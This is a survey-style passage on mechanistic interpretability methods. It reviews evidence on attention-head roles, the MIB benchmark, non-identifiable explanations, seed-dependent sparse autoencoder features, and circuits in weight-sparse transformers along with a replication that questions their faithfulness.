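*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, published in June 2026, applies four tests to attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates and times. The first three check whether removing a head damages the behaviour, whether a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activations, and whether restoring those activations on the same prompt repairs the damage. The fourth moves the activations to a prompt that requires a different computation. If a head represents "add", its activations should make the model add even when the prompt is a subtraction question.

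In the model Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about clock times by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486. For the most important of these heads, restoring its activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. However, a control showed that patching this head's state from one prompt into another changed the model's scores broadly and did not specifically transfer addition. Moving the state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but moving in a state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338.

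In the paper's main results, six single heads and two sets of five heads passed the first three tests, with the repair coming from the prompt positions, but all eight failed the fourth. In five cases, the transferred state had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way. In the other three, the controls moved the answer about as much as the transferred state did.

This is good evidence that the first three tests don't establish a portable role, but weaker evidence that the heads have none, because the experiment might have missed a real one. When a prompt left the task open, inserting a known task direction raised success from 0.267 to 0.800, so the method works in that setting. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is the setting of the fourth test. A tiny network trained for the purpose gave a clear positive result in only one of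 three training runs. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type.

A head might also do a specific job that depends on the rest of the prompt. Its state would then fail to transfer even if the description of its job was correct. The fourth test therefore refutes the claim that a head carries a reusable instruction, but not every claim about its role.

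### A common benchmark

Because tests differ so much, the progress a paper reports can easily come from its choice of test. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of prompts. It has a private test set, public leaderboards and four tasks: the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

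One part of MIB ranks methods for finding circuits. To avoid depending on one circuit size, it computes faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where *C*<sub>k</sub> is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share *k* of the connections. CPR rewards circuits that perform well, so a value of *f* above 1 helps. CMD measures the distance from the model's own behaviour, so overshooting counts as an error and 0 is the best score. The split separates two aims that earlier papers had often mixed: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that do harm.

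MIB also includes a network with a planted indirect-object circuit and measures how well each method ranks the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All CMD scores in the table below use resample ablation.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
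| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. It and its close relatives beat random rankings by a wide margin, so the scores distinguish between methods. But they don't measure a single quality, since exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 and worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered from using fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time can't predict the effect of removing many at once. Mean ablation did slightly better than resample ablation on the planted circuit but far worse on GPT-2, where the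 scoring itself uses resample ablation. A shared benchmark makes results comparable by fixing the type of ablation for everyone, but its rankings then depend on that choice.

The other part of MIB tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Adding 17 and 25 (unlike 30 and 47) requires carrying a 1. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying the value stored there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

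DAS, which uses the hypothesised variable to learn its directions, did best overall, and SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. When the variable was the position of the right answer in easy science questions, DAS averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63% for raw dimensions and 54% for SAE features. DAS did worse on the carry, predicting only 65% of outputs for Llama-3.1 8B and 35% for Gemma even at its best layer. Either DAS failed to find the variable or these models don't add by carrying a 1 as the hypothesis describes.

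*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. One team submitted two methods for locating variables and made significant gains by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps from activations to features. But a more flexible map can fit more hypotheses, just as a powerful probe can memorise arbitrary labels. A high score from such a map is better evidence about the model if the same procedure scores poorly on a network with random weights or on a variable that the model doesn't need for its task.

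## When several explanations fit the same model

An explanation that passes an interventional test fits the model, but a different explanation might pass the same test. Identifiability means that one explanation fits the evidence better than any other.

### A network that computes XOR twice

A network with four hidden units is enough to show the problem. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The hidden units are

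$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$h_3=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\qquad h_4=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

The output is *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄, and the network answers 1 if *y* is above 0.5.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ | *h*₃ + *h*₄ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
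| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher sets *h*₃ and *h*₄ to zero, finds that the network still gets every answer right, and concludes that it counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. Another sets *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero, gets the same result, and concludes that one unit detects "first but not second" and another detects "second but not first". Both circuits pass the test perfectly, though they share no hidden units.

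This disagreement is easy to settle, because the network does both things at once. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 would show that each account omits half the mechanism.

Even if the researchers agree that the circuit has all four units, they can still disagree about what a unit means. If they describe each unit as on or off, they have to choose a cut-off for *h*₁, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 counts as on, *h*₁ computes "at least one input is 1". If only 2 counts as on, it computes "both inputs are 1". With either choice, the on/off states of the four units determine the right answer for every input, so both readings are consistent.

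Another experiment, ablating *h*₃ and *h*₄, can separate the readings. The network still answers correctly, but under the second reading *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both off for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different answers. The second reading therefore leaves out something the network uses. A researcher who checked only consistency would have had no reason to run this experiment.

### Counting the explanations

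In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and test the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched this network for explanations in two directions, each matching a common approach to interpretability research.

In the first search, the researchers looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates such as AND and OR, and kept those in which each unit's value followed from the values of the units feeding into it. This left 45,543 valid readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

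In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They took two logical formulas for XOR and tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of units. A match counted only if swapping a step's value between two inputs always had the same effect in the network as in the formula. Both formulas passed, with a combined 159 perfect matches in different places.

Méloux and colleagues repeated this with other random starts, logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.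 Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, so two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as incompatible. The circuit test also required only correct answers. It had no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' completeness requirement, which would probably have excluded many of the 85. Still, the two formulas that passed the algorithm-first search are different procedures, and both passed a strict causal test.

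The evidence about large networks is less clear. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, so this part of the network was about as small as the XOR examples. They leave open whether the problem shrinks in language models, and argue that anyone who thinks it does should show why.

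### When the map does the work

The algorithm-first search applies causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. Because a variable may be spread over many units, researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate between two inputs, convert back and run the rest of the network. DAS allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the theory doesn't require this.

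Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit the test is trivial. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
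- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the map working like a lookup table. Since every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store that value in one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map implements the algorithm, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce the outputs.

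The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that complex maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable recorded which of the two names came first in the second clause. With a non-linear map, swaps produced the predicted name essentially every time, even in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps' scores rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

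One of the paper's additional experiments suggests a way to choose between explanations. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but scored low when those sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. A map that had found the model's own variable for name order should have worked with new names too. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to these tests.

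A philosophical reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), accepts the theorem. It compares the result to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. It allows that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but denies that every implementation is explanatory. If a child has learned to judge whether two pictures show the same expression by comparing them, we expect the child to be able to compare pictures of arrows too. An algorithm explains a network's success if it supports such predictions about new cases. That requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to something the network uses, because otherwise the network is unlikely to sort new inputs correctly.

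Limiting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but a linear map can still appear to confirm a false explanation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). They looked for this rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. Swaps along the direction they found changed the verb as the false rule predicted, including on held-out sentences. The map had linked a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

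The same problem affects a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. DAS had done poorly on this variable in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, and the slightly more flexible map did much better. But one of the map's directions separated sums with a carry from sums without, while a second, orthogonal direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. Removing the plane that contains both lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs it for addition (though other parts may have compensated). The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not part of any sensible method of addition.

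The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described relied on a dormant direction and a disconnected one. *Parasite Features* shows that two directions the model uses for other purposes can also produce this illusion.

### How far a circuit depends on the analyst

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can vary the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* with the EU AI Act in mind. The Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit is useful evidence in that documentation only if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would submit a compatible account.

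The study uses GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task and the software library that Miller and colleagues released. Before the main runs, Mahale saved the analysis plan and the thresholds for success in a time-stamped record. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation, which gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven circuit-finding methods crashed on this task, leaving 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561 produced a result.

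A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. It recorded whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed in size. A flip means that two combinations lead to different statements. If *n*<sub>c</sub> of the *N* combinations lead to statement *c*, the flip rate is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

which is the chance that two combinations drawn at random disagree. The result was 0.7316 (95% interval 0.7247 to 0.7380), against a threshold of 0.20 set in advance. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 0.89. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%.

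An obvious remedy is for everyone to agree on a setting. Mahale therefore recalculated the flip rate among pairs that shared an option for one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Options planned | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Objective for finding the circuit | 7 | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
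| Score required of the circuit | 3 | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Source of the replacement activations | 4 | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Random seed (which prompts were sampled) | 5 | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Standardising the metric removed the most, but only 0.1377 of the 0.7316. Using the same type of ablation throughout removed only 0.0302, even though analysts who use different types may be asking different questions.

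Circuit size explains far more of the flip rate. The selected circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.2746. Much of the headline rate therefore comes from describing small and large circuits differently, and a small circuit may just be the most important part of a large one. Size also affects the finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the pair still shares only 0.1%.

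The overall flip rate of 0.2746 makes the results look more stable than they are, because all circuits with 5,000 or more connections got the same statement. At each smaller size, the flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58. The statements mostly differed on where in the model the behaviour is located, which is a substantive difference.

The circuits also weren't different routes to the same behaviour. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would give at their accuracy (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015). The circuits did contain some information, since they flipped less often than random circuits of the same size, which had a flip rate of 0.4230.

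The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The discarded combinations left the sample unbalanced, with one of the four metrics supplying 52% of the results. The exact flip rate depends on this mix and on how the program words its statements. The rate stayed between 0.70 and 0.77 when Mahale moved the boundaries between size classes, but was 0.57 when the size term was removed.

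### Features that depend on the random seed

The same question arises for SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

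By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting where it was active. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the feature, although features found by more SAEs had better descriptions on average.

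Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. An older type of SAE, which uses a penalty to keep features rarely active, was more stable than the newer TopK type, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap with small SAEs of that older type on GPT-2. Later in 2025, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argued that researchers should treat consistency across runs as a goal, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for well-chosen TopK SAEs. This average doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, who measured the share of features above a similarity threshold, but it suggests that some of the instability is avoidable.

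An unmatched feature may still be valid. One SAE may have a single feature for legal citations where another has three narrower ones, and both may describe the activations well. But the seed results undermine the idea that one SAE provides a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

### Demanding one explanation or accepting several

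Researchers who want a single explanation have to add assumptions that rule out the others. They can allow only linear maps, but then they will miss any variable that a model stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that models store some variables this way. They can prefer the simplest explanation, but both circuits in the XOR network have two hidden units, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They can also require an explanation to account for everything in the network and justify whatever it leaves out. This gives the right result for the XOR network, but in a large model the explanation could become almost as long as the model, and testing it would take an enormous number of interventions.

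Agreeing on a standard procedure takes less work and would make analysts' reports more alike. But a convention can't show that the chosen metric is right, and analysts who all use the same flawed method will make the same mistake.

Researchers can instead accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Researchers who take this approach can no longer present their explanation as the model's own procedure. They also have to specify which predictions and interventions they tested, because explanations that agree on one set may disagree on another.

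If someone trusted the first researcher's account and deleted *h*₁ and *h*₂ to stop the XOR network from working, the network would still give the right answers. The carry direction in Llama lets a user control the tens digit, but a user who took it for the model's method of addition would wrongly expect removing it to damage the model's arithmetic.

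## A worked case: the circuits of weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary transformer may have thousands of connections, so an analyst tracing a circuit has many to choose from. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most connections before looking for circuits. They trained language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places.

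Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. Training started with every weight in use. After each update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. Spreading one concept over many neurons would waste the few connections available, so they expected each concept to end up in a small number of places.

Training the model with sparse weights seems to matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from image-classifying transformers after ordinary training, and their circuits grew slightly. Under resample ablation, the circuit for a typical image class needed 19.8% of the nodes in dense models and about one percentage point more in models with 70% of their weights removed.

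### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

The circuits in weight-sparse transformers have much smaller units than the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single channel (one number) inside an attention head, or a single point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges.

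The pruning method finds a small circuit for each task as follows:

1. Give every node a switch, or mask. Switching a node off applies mean ablation, with averages from the training data.
2. Leave the model's weights alone and train the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

3. Search for the smallest number of nodes that brings the task loss down to 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

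The averages come from all kinds of Python code rather than from prompts of the same form, as in Wang and colleagues' test, so the circuit must also supply the information that all the prompts in a task share.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had, on average, about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting ordinary code). Matching the pretraining loss matters, since a worse model might have smaller circuits only because it does less. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

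The researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running, and the task loss rose sharply. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections in one circuit as both sufficient and necessary, because deleting "these few edges" makes the model fail. But the paper's test ablates nodes, which disables all their connections, including those outside the circuit. It shows that the nodes are necessary, which is a weaker claim.

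### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand and spent about a day on each. The simplest, for closing strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly.

It depends on one attention head. The head's attention weights come from multiplying a number at the current position, the query, by a number at each earlier one, the key. The number it copies from those positions is the value. The circuit works in three steps:

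1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, the head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second one's as its value. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends mostly to the quotation mark.
3. The head copies the value to the end of the string. A positive number favours a double mark there, and a negative number favours a single one.

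Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere. The quotation mark then gets a weight of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 9), or about 0.94, so the head outputs 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

This account is mechanically transparent in the demanding sense, but it covers only part of what these components do. The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges between them, and the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues therefore also examined how some nodes behave on ordinary code. One channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They call this example cherry-picked and say that other nodes are less tidy.

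### Mistakes that a circuit predicted

The second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One value channel detects open brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far to measure nesting depth. A second head produces the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count, and Gao and colleagues used this weakness to predict when the model would fail. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.075.

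| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets produced | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. On long nested lists it closed only one bracket, and its errors tracked the drop in the channel that stores the average. A stray bracket in a code comment made it close two brackets on a flat list. The researchers confirmed the long-list failure in the unpruned model, which is much better evidence than another good score for the circuit would have been. They had used the circuit to find a mistake that the task's own prompts did not reveal.

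Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they too rely on a mechanism that weakens as the text gets longer, but many different mechanisms could do that.

The bracket circuit needed more manual work than the string circuit. The researchers removed some components they considered redundant and scaled up others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. To check one case, they replaced a later layer's contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of an earlier layer's. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The increase is more than a sixth of the total effect, so the two contributions are not quite interchangeable, though the researchers call it comparatively negligible.

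The account of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, is only partial. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and copies the type.

### Limits that the researchers state

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, so they don't show how readable a typical circuit is. Across all 20 tasks, the evidence for interpretability is circuit size, which Gao and colleagues call only a proxy. A small circuit can be hard to understand, and in the more complex circuits some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

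Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips multiply full blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. The researchers therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. They describe this result as preliminary. It shows that a feature can carry over between the models, but it doesn't show that both use the same circuit.

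The most important limitation here is the faithfulness test. "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" acknowledges that mean ablation is imperfect and that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, which would also require activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. The paper argues that an artificial average is more likely to lower a circuit's score than to raise it. That is plausible for averages inserted at random, but the pruning method tries many combinations of ablations and keeps those that score well, so it can select the unusual cases in which the averages raise the score.

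### A replication with four warning signs

In February 2026, Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published a replication on the online forum LessWrong. Drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at another AI company. He trained two-layer models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks:

- complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she"
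- complete sentences such as "when mia was at the park, leo hugged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name
- end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the unpruned models and found four reasons to doubt that they were faithful.

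The first came from a nonsense task. Drori changed the first task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a typical probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar result. The nonsense task works as a null baseline, much like a test on a random network. The real circuit's smaller size counts in its favour, but finding a small, accurate circuit doesn't show that the model performs the task.

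Another circuit left out a step that the model relies on to find the name. In the full model, a head at the end of the sentence attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned version it spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The pruned circuit works only because its remaining value channels are nearly inactive except on names.

Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One node in a pruned model was negative for questions and close to zero for other sentences, so it looked like a question detector. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish questions from other sentences. Another node tracked the first person's gender at the end of the sentence, but only after pruning.

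The last warning sign was a failure on new inputs. Drori pruned for the "him" or "her" task using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun in same-gender sentences.

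The problem is partly due to the prompts, which could not distinguish the two rules. The full model may also contain traces of both rules, in which case the pruned circuits are incomplete rather than entirely spurious. Either way, the circuits make false predictions about the model, and an analyst who ran the pruning once could easily have ended up with one of them.

### What the replication leaves standing

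Drori tested circuits from smaller models on English tasks, not OpenAI's own circuits. He set the ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". He concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising.

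The criticism still applies to Gao and colleagues' method, because both versions reward a circuit for being small and accurate, not for working as the full model does. It matters most for the 16-fold figure, an average over 20 tasks that depends on the pruned circuits alone. The figure shows that pruning can find smaller working circuits in sparse models, but not that those models normally use them. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because it correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model, and the string circuit has some support from nodes that keep their meaning on ordinary code.

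### How to stop pruning from inventing circuits

Pruning can produce new behaviour by removing a component that was cancelling another's effect. Suppose one node adds 5 points to the score of the word "when" after a female name and another subtracts 5. If pruning removes the second, the first becomes a circuit for the nonsense task. One commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems in related work and argued that, in a large enough network, cancellations like this can yield almost any result with very few nodes.

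Drori identified another route through layer normalisation, which divides a vector of activations by its overall size. Suppose the final vector in the full model has size 10, with 1 unit pointing towards the right answer, so the signal after division is 0.1. If pruning leaves a vector of size 1 with 0.5 units in that direction, the signal becomes 0.5, five times as strong, even though half the original contribution has gone. Gao and colleagues' models also normalise their activations, so pruning could strengthen the signal in their circuits in the same way.

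The remedy is to freeze the divisors at their values in the full model, which would reduce the signal in this example to 0.05. When Drori did this, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. The new circuits did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, perhaps because of the pruning settings he had chosen for each. Freezing therefore stops a circuit from lowering its loss by changing the divisors, but it doesn't make the circuits reliably faithful.

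The commenter proposed a more general remedy, which is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen by an adversary, instead of ablating all of those nodes at once. The adversary is a second optimiser that chooses which nodes to ablate so as to make the loss as high as possible. In the example with "when", it would leave the second node on, and the false circuit would fail. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit too. *Interpreting language model parameters*, from May 2026, uses adversarial ablation for a related purpose, splitting the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simpler parts.

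### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, left the rest of the model unpruned, and looked for the places in ordinary text where the predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each an attempt to specify when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the function picks out the words "import" and "from".

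To test a function, they switched the weight back on only where the function said it mattered, and then only everywhere else. If *L*₀ is the intact model's loss, *L*₁ the loss without the weight and *L* the loss with the weight partly restored, the share of the damage repaired is

$$r = 1 - \frac{L - L_0}{L_1 - L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring the weight only at the chosen positions lowers the loss to 2.001, which undoes 0.9 of the increase. Restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.008, which undoes 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so it is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function may select at most half of all positions, so one that selected them at random could score no more than about 0.5.

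The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass on average over ten fresh samples of text, by a margin too large to attribute to noise.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
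| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share an architecture and training text, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. It also supports his distinction between the training and the pruning. The absolute rates are less certain, because they varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the easier test on one fresh sample.

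Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of the parameters in these sparse models have explanations. In a model with 99% zeros, this method would count 99% of the parameters as explained even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. A pass rate of 15% among the nonzero weights adds only 0.15 percentage points.

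A passing function specifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. Most of the functions only check for particular words or characters, which restricts what the method can find. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could examine only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also look back up to eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

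## From chosen examples to whole models and larger ones

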